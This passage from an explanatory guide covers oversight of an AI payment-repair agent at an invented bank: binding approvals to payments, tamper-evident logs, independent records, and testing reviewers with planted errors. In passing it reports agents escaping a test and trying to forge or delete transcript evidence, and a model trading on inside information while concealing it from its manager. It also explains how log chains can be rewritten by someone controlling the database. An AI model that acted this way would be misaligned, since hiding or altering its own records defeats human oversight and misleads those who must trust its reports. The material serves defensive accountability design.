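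In the meantime, the invented bank can give each monitor an inventory entry, as it does for each agent. Perrin might propose the thresholds, risk staff test them independently, and Dallow approve them. The entry should name who receives the alarms and who may change the settings. Perrin should not be able to change the settings alone, because he is also responsible for clearing the queue and a less sensitive alarm would make that easier.

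## Recording that a person was engaged in an action

Suppose Ruth Dallow adopts the scheme in the previous section, so that a reviewer approves every payment the agent redirects to an account new to the customer. In March, a customer complains that a payment from December went to a stranger, and the bank replies that a person approved it. The reviewer has handled several thousand payments since then and doesn't remember this one, so the bank has to rely on records made at the time.

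### Four claims that people confuse

"A person reviewed it" can mean that the bank assigned a reviewer, that the case reached the reviewer, that the reviewer examined it, or that the reviewer's decision determined what happened. A bank may have strong evidence for one of these and none for the others.

| Claim | Record that supports it | What could still have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The bank assigned a reviewer | A rota or queue entry with a name, made before the payment | The reviewer was at lunch |
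| The case reached the reviewer | An entry from the review system that it displayed the case in the reviewer's logged-in session, with a copy of the screen | The reviewer did not read it |
| The reviewer examined it | Signs of work on the case, such as a call to the customer or a reason that mentions a specific fact | The reviewer misunderstood the case |
| The decision governed the payment | An entry from the payment system that it found an approval for this exact payment before releasing it | The decision was wrong |

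Examination is the hardest to show. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that even complete records cannot establish what an approver understood. Timing is better evidence that a reviewer did not examine a case than that they did. Nobody can compare two account numbers with a customer's payment history in two seconds, but a reviewer who leaves a case open for four minutes may have been doing something else.

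A reviewer who responds to the content of a case leaves better evidence of having read it than one who only writes "approve". *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) includes an illustrative log from an email agent. Some lines record that the system put an approval request in a person's queue and was waiting for a response, which is evidence only that it sent the case to someone. A later line contains a response asking to change the date of an event, so whoever wrote it had probably read the draft.

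To show that reviewers' decisions control payments, the bank should look at refusals. If the queue automatically releases a payment after ten minutes without an answer, a refusal in the eleventh minute does not stop it. The bank can check that no payment reviewers refused last month was sent.

### The action record

An action record is the stored account of one agent action. In this example, three systems write the record so that it does not depend on the agent's own log: the payment system, the review system that displays cases to staff, and a gateway, which is software that every request to or from the agent must pass through. A "fingerprint" is a short code that software computes from data to detect any later change.

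This is the record for a payment that reviewer Asha Nolan approved on 2 December:

| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Trace number | P-31862 | Payment system |
| Agent and model version | RA-01, version 14 of its inventory entry, with the exact model version | Gateway |
| Instruction | Customer's order to pay £6,240 to Harrow Timber, code 99-14-62, account ending 5518; version 9 of the agent's standing instructions | Payment system and gateway |
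| Data relied on | That day's code directory, two years of the customer's payments, and the receiving bank's reply that the name matches the account | Gateway |
| Proposed action | Change the code to 99-41-62 and release £6,240 | Gateway |
| Rule that triggered review | The account is new to the customer | Payment system |
| What the reviewer was shown | Both codes, the full account number, the name check and the payment history, with a stored copy of the screen | Review system |
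| Time of display | 11:03:20, in Nolan's session | Review system |
| Time of decision | 11:07:55 | Review system |
| Decision and reason | Approved. "Phoned customer on the number we hold. She read 99-41-62 from the invoice." | Nolan, through the review system |
| Action executed | £6,240 to 99-41-62, account ending 5518, at 11:07:57; fingerprint matches the approved payment | Payment system |
| Result | Receiving bank credited the account at 11:08:04 | Payment system |

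Nolan's reason is useful because the bank can check it against its telephone system's log, which neither Nolan nor the agent writes. The log should include a call to that customer between 11:03 and 11:08.

Later the same day, the bank stored this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trace number | P-31907 |
| Agent and model version | RA-01, current version |
| Instruction | Repair rejected payment |
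| Data relied on | Code directory and customer history |
| Proposed action | Correct bank code and release £7,900 |
| Rule that triggered review | New account |
| What the reviewer was shown | Agent's summary: "Two digits swapped. Low risk." |
| Time of display | 14:22:07 |
| Time of decision | 14:22:09 |
| Decision and reason | Approved by A. Nolan. "Details verified." |
| Action executed | Payment released |
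| Result | Successful |

Every field in the record has an entry, so an audit that looks for blanks would pass it. But by March nobody will know what "current version" meant in December. The screen showed no account number, so Nolan could not have checked one there. "Details verified" is the form's default text and appears on hundreds of other cases. "Payment released" does not identify the account that received the money, so nobody can compare the payment with the approval. The record proves that someone or something using Nolan's session pressed a button at 14:22:09. She may have studied the case on another screen first, so the record doesn't prove that she was careless.

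*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a log's format omits a field, nobody can use the log to check any rule that depends on that field, however many events the log contains. For example, if the bank never stores the account that received the money, it cannot check whether payments match their approvals.

Zhao and colleagues recommend that a firm specify four things before anyone opens the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "People review risky payments" specifies none of these. The bank could instead claim that, for every payment RA-01 sent to a new account in December, a reviewer approved the account and amount before the payment left, under version 3 of its review policy. It would name the payment and review systems as the sources. One payment without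 an approval would contradict the claim, but supporting it would require evidence about every such payment. If the bank had lost an hour of approval records, the claim would be undecidable unless another payment had already contradicted it.

### Binding an approval to the exact payment

Nolan's approval is worth little if the agent can change the account number afterwards. The bank can prevent this in four steps:

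1. The payment system writes the proposed payment in a fixed format, including the trace number, bank code, account, amount, currency and payment route.
2. It computes a hash of that text. A hash function turns data of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length. With a good function, even a small change gives a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another payment with the same one.
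3. The review system displays the same data to Nolan. If she approves, it signs an approval that contains the fingerprint, using a key that the agent cannot reach.
4. Just before release, the payment system computes the fingerprint again from the payment that is about to leave. It releases the payment only if the fingerprints match, the signature is genuine, and the approval has neither expired nor been used before.

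In *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026) tested a design of this kind on 36 simulated attempts to get an unauthorised action through. The attempts included switching the recipient or payment route after the check, and using one permission twice. All 36 succeeded when the agent had direct access to execution, and 20 succeeded when its rules were checked in the same software layer that ran the agent. With a separate control that tied each permission to a hash, none succeeded, and all eight legitimate actions still went through.

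These results show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often it would prevent losses in a bank. Gong and colleagues wrote the test cases themselves and used no live language model. They note that a perfect score is expected when a control is mandatory.

The fixed format matters because a hash function works on exact characters. Brömme (2026) warns in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that two systems can describe the same event differently and so compute different hashes. If one writes "6240" and the other "6,240.00", the payment system will refuse a payment that Nolan properly approved. Staff who see this happen every day may ask for a way around the check.

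The fingerprint must cover every detail that could redirect the money. Zhao and colleagues found that a draft internet standard for agent identity requires a log to include the action an agent requested, but not details such as the recipient, so a log could meet the standard's minimum without showing where a payment went.

A matching fingerprint is also misleading if the reviewer saw something else. *I-HITL* (2026), a paper on proving human approval, criticises an existing approval product because its app displays a description that the agent wrote and that isn't tied to the proof of approval. At the invented bank, an agent could describe a payment as "Harrow Timber, code corrected" while the payment went to another account. The review screen should therefore take the account and amount directly from the data that the payment system hashed.

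The bank should also avoid recording general permission as if it were individual approval. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes separate markers for an agent acting within its mandate and for an action that a human specifically approved. When a human approved the action, the record also carries the approver's signature over a hash of the data. Payments that leave under Dallow's standing limits should have only the mandate marker, because nobody looked at them individually.

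### How a tamper-evident log works

Binding protects the payment but not the record of it. Someone with access to the database could later change the time of Nolan's decision or delete a refusal. A tamper-evident log does not prevent this, but it lets an auditor detect it, because each entry's hash covers the hash of the entry before:

**h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)**

Here r_i is the content of entry i, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts with a fixed value, h_0. To add an entry, the software joins the previous hash to the new content, hashes the result and stores the new hash with the entry.

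In a toy version that can be checked by hand, each entry is a two-digit number and the "hash" is the remainder after dividing by 97. The starting value is 11, and the entries are 40 for the display, 25 for the decision and 68 for the release. The first calculation joins 11 and 40 to make 1140, which leaves a remainder of 73. Later, somebody changes the decision from 25 to 26.

| Entry | Original calculation | Calculation after the change |
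|---|---|---|
| Display | 1140 gives 73 | 1140 gives 73 |
| Decision | 7325 gives 50 | 7326 gives 51 |
| Release | 5068 gives 24 | 5168 gives 27 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 27 at the end, but the stored value is 24. The release entry did not change, but its hash no longer matches because it depends on the decision before it. This toy example has only 97 possible hash values, which would make forgery easy. A real log would use a function such as SHA-256, whose hashes are usually written as 64 characters.

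*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents from outside the machines they run on, also gives every entry a sequence number. Its checker recalculates the chain from the start and reports the first break, including any gap in the numbers. But someone who controls the whole database could alter an entry and recalculate the hashes from that point on, or delete the most recent entries, and the chain would still pass the check. The bank therefore needs to keep copies of the latest hash somewhere that person cannot reach.

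Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action before execution and writing a tamper-evident record. This is hardly noticeable even when an agent releases a payment in three seconds.

### False entries and missing events

A hash chain protects an entry only after it is written, so if the agent's software writes "reviewer approved" when nobody approved, the chain will preserve the false entry.

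In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a coding agent's harness, the software that runs an agent and usually writes its log. They made the harness omit the model's reply from the log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The harness's own hash chain verified all 28 false records.

They also found gaps in the records that they had not created. SWE-agent, a widely used coding system, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model. It had rejected some of the model's replies without saving either the reply or the rejection, so the records looked complete.

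Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, panels of three people detected 37% of the altered copies by majority vote and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals.

Zhao and colleagues explain why an agent's log cannot prove its own completeness. If an agent sends a payment without approval in December and leaves it out of its log, the log is identical to the one it would have produced had it never sent that payment. An auditor who reads only the log therefore cannot tell whether every payment was approved. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signature is valid in both cases.

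The payment system should therefore keep its own record of every instruction it receives, in a store that neither the agent nor the team running the agent can change. The bank can then compare this record with the agent's log to find payments that the log omits and logged payments that may never have happened. Dai and colleagues used a similar comparison, with a separate log of what passed between the harness and the model. It found 64 of 66 alterations in previously unseen records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. The advantage over human readers is large, but these were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so a bank would have to measure its own results.

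Two logs can still agree on something false if both depend on the same source. In another of their experiments, Dai and colleagues changed failed software tests into passes before either the model or its record received the results. The separate log of messages to the model then contained the same false results. A log of how the test program itself had finished exposed the change in all 11 runs in which a test had failed. At the invented bank, a faulty lookup tool might wrongly report a matching name to the agent, the gateway and Nolan's screen. To detect the error, the bank would have to check the receiving bank's original reply.

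*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the outside service an agent calls should sign a receipt with its own key. The receipt includes the time, whether the action succeeded, and hashes of the request and reply. Neither the agent nor the firm running it could forge the receipt. But Figuera acknowledges that services have little reason to issue receipts today, that a service could collude with the firm, and that an agent that never calls the service leaves no receipt. Banks are better placed than most firms because they already receive confirmations from payment networks and other banks, and they should keep the originals rather than the agent's summary of them.

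Outside timestamping helps detect records that somebody rewrites later. Every hour, the bank could send its latest hash to an independent service, which returns it with a signed time. If somebody inserts an approval at 16:00 for a payment that left at 11:07, the chain will no longer match the hash from noon. As Brömme explains, the timestamp proves that the data existed by that time, but not exactly when the event happened or whether the entry was true. With hourly timestamps, somebody could still rewrite the most recent hour of records, which covers 1,200 payments handled by the bank's agent. To shorten that window, the bank could send a hash every minute or immediately after each approval of a large payment.

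Agents, as well as dishonest staff, may tamper with records. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Brömme, the independent investigators METR and Redwood Research found that agents had tried to forge, edit or delete evidence in their transcripts. A firm should not keep its only record of an agent where the agent can change it.

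### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

RA-01 might write that it changed the code for payment P-31862 because the payee's name matched. This explanation is more text from the same model, which may have produced the repair in some other way. It could have copied a similar repair from its memory and mentioned the name check because explanations of repairs usually do.

Ren and colleagues describe several studies that found such mismatches. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri et al., 2025) compared models' accounts of which financial data had mattered with a statistical estimate of each input's influence, and the two did not match. The estimate is imperfect, so this doesn't prove that every explanation was false, but it is a good reason to check explanations before accepting them. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) studied agents that set prices. The model that colluded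 most was open about its intention to cooperate, but its stated reasoning did not faithfully reflect how it reached its decisions.

An explanation can also hide misconduct. Ren and colleagues recount an experiment that put GPT-4, a model much older than today's, in the role of a trader and gave it inside information. In most runs the model traded on the information, and its reports to its manager usually concealed this. Those reports would have misled an auditor who had no other evidence.

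The bank can test an explanation by changing the input that supposedly mattered. It might run the repair 50 times with the name check and 50 times without it, on copies that cannot send money. If the agent proposes the same code about equally often, the name check probably had little influence. A single rerun would not be enough, because leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time in Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), cited by Ren and colleagues. The bank also needs the exact model version, which a supplier may no longer offer.

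The agent's explanations are still worth keeping because they can suggest where an investigator should look or reveal that the agent misread an instruction. Gong and colleagues' design stores the model's reasons separately from the record of which rules the action passed, and only the rules can authorise the action. The review screen should likewise put the evidence first and label the explanation as the agent's own. If another AI model summarises the records for an auditor, a person should check where its statements come from. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the models overstated by 18 to 55 percentage points the share of their evidence that rested on more than the agent's own words.

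### Storage, privacy and staff monitoring

Storage is probably the smallest cost. If each of the invented bank's 12,000 daily payments produced 50 kilobytes of records, the bank would store 600 megabytes a day, or about 1.3 terabytes over six years. Full transcripts of the agent's work could be twenty times larger. An independent log adds more. The one Dai and colleagues kept took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, mainly because some harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step. Brömme suggests timestamping routine events in batches and important ones individually. The bank can do this without dropping any of the fields it needs to check its rules.

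Privacy is a harder problem. Jenkins and colleagues describe a paradox in which the logs that make agents accountable can also become a form of surveillance. The bank's records contain customers' names, account numbers and payment histories. Jenkins and colleagues suggest layered access, so that people see only what they need to answer their questions. An auditor checking whether approvals came before payments needs times and fingerprints but not the customer's other payments, while an investigator handling a complaint needs the full record of one case.

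The bank should send only hashes to an outside timestamping service. A hash of an account number alone gives little protection, because a computer can quickly hash all 100 million eight-digit numbers and find the match. The bank should add a long random value to the data before hashing it and keep that value private.

The aiAuthZ design lets the bank delete personal data while keeping a chain that reveals every deletion. It encrypts the sensitive content and stores it beside the chain, which covers a hash of the content and the decision but not the encrypted copy. When the retention period ends, the system erases the copy, keeps the row and adds an entry recording the erasure, so the chain still verifies. The bank can then show that Nolan approved something at 11:07:55, but not what she saw, so it should not erase the content while a complaint is still likely. It should also take legal advice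 on whether the remaining hashes count as personal data.

Recording reviewers' engagement also means monitoring staff. A bank that wants stronger proof could log every mouse movement or use a camera to follow reviewers' eyes. This might show that Nolan looked at the account number, but not that she understood it, and it would treat her as a suspect all day. UK data protection law covers employees, so the bank needs a lawful reason to monitor them, has to tell them about it, and should collect no more than it needs. For most payments, it should be enough to record the time of display, the documents opened and the reviewer's specific reason for the decision.

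Managers should not rank reviewers by how long they spend on each case. If Nolan learns that quick decisions count against her, she can leave a simple case open while she does something else. The times would then be useless as evidence, and the queue would get longer.

Ren and colleagues note that neither the American rule on brokers' records nor the EU's AI Act settles whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts, retrieved data, memory changes and reasoning. Each firm has to set its own periods where the law does not. The invented bank might choose these:

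| Record | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Action records, including copies of reviewers' screens | Six years | UK customers can normally take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service up to six years after the event |
| Full transcripts of the agent's work | 13 months | Covers a yearly audit with a month to spare |
| Detailed logs of reviewers' clicks, if the bank keeps any | 90 days | Enough to investigate a recent fault |
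| Hashes and outside timestamps | As long as the records they protect | Auditors need them to verify the records |

After a complaint or an incident, the bank should suspend deletion of every record linked to the payment. It also has to tell its suppliers promptly, because a supplier that keeps its logs for 30 days may otherwise delete its evidence before the investigation starts.

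## Testing whether reviewers could have caught the error

The record of payment P-31862 shows that Asha Nolan phoned the customer before she approved it, but the agent had the right code, so there was no error for her to catch. The record doesn't show what she would have done if the agent had chosen the wrong account, which is what a customer or supervisor will ask about after a bad payment. The bank can find out only by showing reviewers payments that contain errors and counting how many they stop.

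### What a reviewer needs in order to intervene

According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), a book chapter by the legal scholar Melanie Fink on the AI Act's oversight article organises effective oversight around the person's authority, their comprehension of the system and their working environment. For payment reviewers, testing information, competence, authority and time is more practical because a shortfall in each has a different remedy: a better screen, training, support from managers and more staff, respectively. Stop controls need separate drills because a reviewer could spot the error and press a stop button that doesn't work.

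The bank can test whether reviewers had enough information without involving them. Someone from the risk team gathers records of payments the bank knows were wrong and checks whether the review screen showed anything that contradicted the agent's proposal. If the money went to a company with almost the same name as the right one, and the screen showed only names, even a careful reviewer would have missed the error. People who review the actions of coding agents, which write and run software, have the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request gave users too little information, because it showed the agent's command but not how it would affect their files.

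Competence is the ability to recognise an error when the facts are on the screen. The bank can test it by giving reviewers a mix of correct and wrong payments in a quiet room with no time limit. It should repeat the test at least yearly, because people who only check repairs may forget how to make them. Perrin could help reviewers keep the skill by having each of them repair a few payments by hand every week.

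A reviewer has authority if they can refuse a payment without asking anyone and without suffering for it. The written procedure may grant this authority, but the bank should also check how many earlier refusals a manager reversed and whether refusing a payment counted against the reviewer's daily target. An exercise can add some pressure, such as a message that an important customer needs the money by noon.

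### How much time reviewers really have

The bank's six reviewers have 126 seconds for each of the 1,200 daily referrals only if they spend seven hours on nothing else and the cases arrive evenly.

| Situation | Seconds per referral |
|---|---|
| Reviewers do nothing but review | 126 |
| Each spends 45 minutes a day on breaks and meetings | 112 |
| The same, with one reviewer absent | 94 |
| A busy hour with 240 referrals and four reviewers on shift | 60 |

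Nolan's check took 275 seconds, including the phone call. If every referral needed that long, the team could finish about 550 of the 1,200. Staff who clear the queue every day must be doing a quicker check, and the bank should find out what they leave out.

Requiring approval only for payments to new accounts would give reviewers about 300 seconds per case. Breaks and meetings reduce this to 270 seconds, slightly less than Nolan needed, and having one reviewer absent reduces it to 225. A seventh reviewer would raise it to 315 seconds when nobody is absent, so Dallow has a reason to hire one.

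To set a limit, the bank can time experienced reviewers on cases they judge correctly when under no pressure. The limit should allow for slower cases as well as average ones, and the review software should stop assigning cases to anyone who has reached it. The remaining cases can wait for a while because the service has a four-hour impact tolerance.

The workload sum can prove that a proper check was impossible, but it can't show how many errors a reviewer would catch with more time. Research on the effect of time pressure is inconclusive. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI support, notes that whether time pressure increases reliance on AI may depend on the task.

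### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises two kinds of error that researchers distinguish. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, as Nolan would if she approved a wrong code that the customer's payment history contradicts. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag, as she would if she overlooked a duplicate payment because the agent's summary didn't mention it.

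The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. A review screen that lets reviewers approve a payment with one click but requires a form to refuse it therefore seems likely to encourage approval.

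The bias is more common in some groups than in others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares members of the American public with people at the West Point military academy. Participants made an identification, saw advice from an AI and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to follow incorrect advice in 9.0% of cases, and people at West Point did so in 3.9%. The experiment did not test errors of omission.

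Laboratory studies may well exaggerate the problem. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and studies that did find bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Payment reviewers are more like these experts than the online workers, but they repeat the same task hundreds of times, which a half-hour experiment does not reproduce.

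Two changes to the review screen might help. *Trusting the Tool* cites research finding that people rely less on a machine when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. The bank could show Nolan the rejected payment and the customer's history, ask which code she thinks is right, and only then reveal the agent's choice. This takes longer, so the bank may want to reserve it for the largest payments. Adding explanations is less dependable, because they can increase reliance on the machine. They reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the whole task, so a link to the customer's invoice would probably help Nolan more than a paragraph of the agent's reasoning.

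### What experiments with finance staff have tested

No published experiment seems to have had finance staff approve or refuse an AI agent's actions. The closest is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. In 2023, they recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, 705 from banking and the rest from human resources. The bankers chose which applicant to lend to in each of 12 pairs, and were paid according to how much one of their chosen borrowers repaid in a game. Some decided alone, while others had advice from either an AI designed to be fair or one that took gender and nationality into account.

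The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had told them which they were using. They did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The discriminatory AI still shifted choices against women and Italians, so people can ignore much of an AI's good advice and also adopt some of its errors.

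In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants asked for guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions were correct. They also saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. This matters for the test of authority because a reviewer who believes the bank wants payments to go out may not refuse one, even with clear authority to do so.

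A lending game is a poor guide to how many misdirected payments Nolan would catch, because the bankers had to predict how strangers would behave, while Nolan can phone the customer and ask for the code.

### How people approve agents' requests

Software developers have far more experience of approving agents' actions than bankers do. A coding agent may ask the developer for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not by itself prove inattention. The difference does suggest that people engage more with a few substantial decisions than with many small ones.

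Anthropic also ran an experiment that gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

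Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. A bank would need to run the same comparison on payments.

There are reasons to be careful with these results. Anthropic was promoting the automated check when it published them. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not damage anything they cared about, so developers protecting their own work might do better. Even the automated check missed 11%, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, a category that covers most of a bank's payment systems.

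Careful people may also pay attention to the wrong thing. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of an incident or worrying practice were more likely to do this than those who did not (70% compared with 43%). Heavier use of agents might explain some of this gap, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used them.

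These are developers' own reports, from a sample that doesn't represent the profession, but they still give reason to be wary of relying on awareness training. However, developers who inspected the exact changes the agent had made to the code also tended to review several dangerous types of action more closely. The equivalent for a payment reviewer is a screen that puts the old and new account details side by side.

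People can also supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in when needed, without approving every action. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the coding agent work without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but an interruption rate doesn't show how many harmful actions the users missed. A late interruption is also less likely to help with an instant payment than with most code.

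### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made the best-known argument against relying on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can do the oversight required, though the evidence suggests that people often cannot. Officials follow bad advice from algorithms, and training does not reliably remove this bias. When they do override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. The policy then makes a flawed system look safe and shifts blame for the system's errors from the agency that bought it to the official who used it.

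Green would require institutions to justify an algorithm before using it and to provide evidence that any human oversight works. At the invented bank, Dallow would have to show that reviewers catch wrong payments before she could count their approval as a safeguard.

Green's evidence comes largely from decisions about people, such as whether a defendant is likely to offend again. An official can't check that prediction at the time, while a payment reviewer can often check an account number against an invoice or a phone call. Payment review may therefore work better than his examples suggest, if reviewers have time to make those checks. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes his observation that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. His argument doesn't rule out good human review, but he is right to put the burden of proof on the institution that relies on it.

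### What approval rates and decision times can show

A bank already has plenty of figures about its reviewers, and most of them are poor evidence of whether they catch errors. Suppose the team approves 99% of its 1,200 referrals and refuses 12. At least three quite different situations could produce that result:

| Situation | Wrong payments referred | Wrong payments refused | Correct payments refused | Wrong payments released |
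|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good agent and attentive reviewers | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| A worse agent and inattentive reviewers | 60 | 12 | 0 | 48, worth £192,000 |
| A good agent and reviewers who refuse the wrong cases | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12, worth £48,000 |

The override rate, the share of the agent's proposals that reviewers refuse or change, has the same weakness. A rise from 1% to 3% could mean that the agent has got worse, that reviewers have become more careful, or that a new reviewer distrusts the agent. The bank should follow up a sample of both refusals and approvals to see which were correct. Customer complaints will reveal some of the errors that reviewers missed, but late.

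Changes in these figures are a reason to investigate. If one reviewer's approval rate jumps to 100% after lunch, or decision times halve when the queue is long, someone should look at the cases. Very short decision times can also show that a reviewer didn't have time for a proper check. But the bank can't calculate the share of errors caught from these figures, because it doesn't know how many errors there were. To measure that share, it has to insert known errors itself.

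### Testing with planted errors

In a planted-error test, the bank puts wrong payments among the reviewers' ordinary cases and records which ones they refuse. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to labor-intensive measurements of how well oversight works. Planted-error tests are among the labor-intensive ones, but the work would be modest for this bank. Sixty cases at five minutes each would take five hours of reviewers' time, plus the time needed to prepare them.

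Suppose the reviewers catch 51 of the 60, or 85%. Another 60 cases would probably give a slightly different result, so the bank should report a range. One standard method, the Wilson interval, uses this formula:

**(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

Here p is the share caught (0.85), n is the number of cases (60), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.829 plus or minus 0.090, or about 74% to 92%. If the bank repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate.

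If Dallow requires reviewers to catch at least 80% of such errors, a result of 51 out of 60 is not enough to show that they do, because the true rate could plausibly be 75%. With 204 out of 240, the rate is still 85%, but the interval narrows to about 80% to 89%. The bank could reach 240 cases by planting 20 a month for a year, as long as the review process stayed much the same.

Results for individuals are far less certain. A reviewer who catches eight out of ten has an interval of about 49% to 94%, which fits both a poor reviewer and an excellent one, so the bank should not rank staff on such numbers. The formula also treats every case as an independent trial, so the team's interval may be too narrow if one or two reviewers account for most of the misses.

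The test must also count false alarms, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch all 60 errors but also block every correct payment. If reviewers refuse 4% of correct payments, 48 customers a day will have their payments held up.

If reviewers miss too many errors, the bank can repeat the test under different conditions to find out why. It might give the team comparable errors and unlimited time. If reviewers who caught 33 out of 60 at their usual pace now catch 56, they can recognise the errors and need fewer cases. If they still miss half, the bank should look at the screen and the training before it hires anyone.

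### Choosing errors that resemble real ones

The best source of planted errors is the agent itself. The bank can run it on old payments in a copy of the system that cannot send money, and keep the cases it gets wrong. It can find others in complaints and near misses, or get them from the fraud team. Someone in risk or audit should choose which errors to plant, since Perrin's team might pick ones they already know how to catch.

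The set should include errors of commission, where the agent confidently recommends the wrong account, and errors of omission, where its recommendation looks ordinary but it fails to mention a problem, such as an invoice the customer already paid last week. A few cases should be ambiguous, because the bank wants a person to exercise judgement. In a case study of lending, the German research institute HIIG concludes that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in such cases.

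The bank should decide the proportion of easy and difficult errors before the test and report the results for each. Otherwise, it could raise the catch rate from 70% to 90% by planting a larger share of easy errors. It should also avoid planting too many at once, because reviewers who see an error every ten minutes will probably look harder than those who see one a week.

### Keeping planted errors out of live payments

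Anthropic's experiment changed only the text that testers saw, so approving the dangerous command could not run it. The bank can do the same by creating planted cases only in the review system. The payment system should hold no payment with a planted case's trace number, and should reject the separate signing key that the review system uses for tests. Then, even if a reviewer approves the wrong account, no money is released. Before the first test, engineers should try to make a planted case pay out, and at the end of each day someone should check that none did.

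Nolan may ring the customer about a planted case, and a real customer would be alarmed to hear about a payment they never ordered. Planted cases should therefore use invented customers whose phone numbers reach a member of the test team with a prepared answer. The bank should also record which cases are planted, in a place reviewers can't see, so that staff can later exclude them from approval rates and auditors can tell them from real payments.

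### Avoiding training for the test

Reviewers will talk to one another and soon learn to recognise planted cases, for example because the test customers all joined the bank in the same month or the cases arrive on Tuesday mornings. The results then no longer show how well reviewers catch errors in ordinary work. The bank should vary the customers, amounts and times, and avoid reusing errors. It can also ask reviewers afterwards which cases they thought were planted. If they guess much better than chance, the bank should give the result less weight.

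Feedback helps reviewers learn, and the bankers in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues wanted more of it. But reviewers who have just learned about one kind of error may focus on it and neglect others. The bank can explain most of the planted cases after each round but leave some types of error unexplained. If reviewers improve only on the types they have discussed, they have learned to do better on the test without getting better at catching other errors.

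The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's first interactions with a system strongly shape their later behaviour. A new reviewer whose first 500 cases are all correct may conclude that checking is a formality, so planted errors should appear from the first week.

Staff should know that the bank runs these tests, how it uses the results, and that a single miss won't lead to discipline. Secret testing would be harder to justify under data protection law and would probably make reviewers treat every odd case as a trap. Staff don't need to know when the tests happen.

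### Who takes the blame when a reviewer misses an error

If a wrong payment goes out with Nolan's approval, her name is the easiest one to find. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage, and found that responsibility may fall on a person who had limited control over what the system did. A moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver. MIT Technology Review quotes that passage in its account of Elish's work and also compares such people to a "liability sponge".

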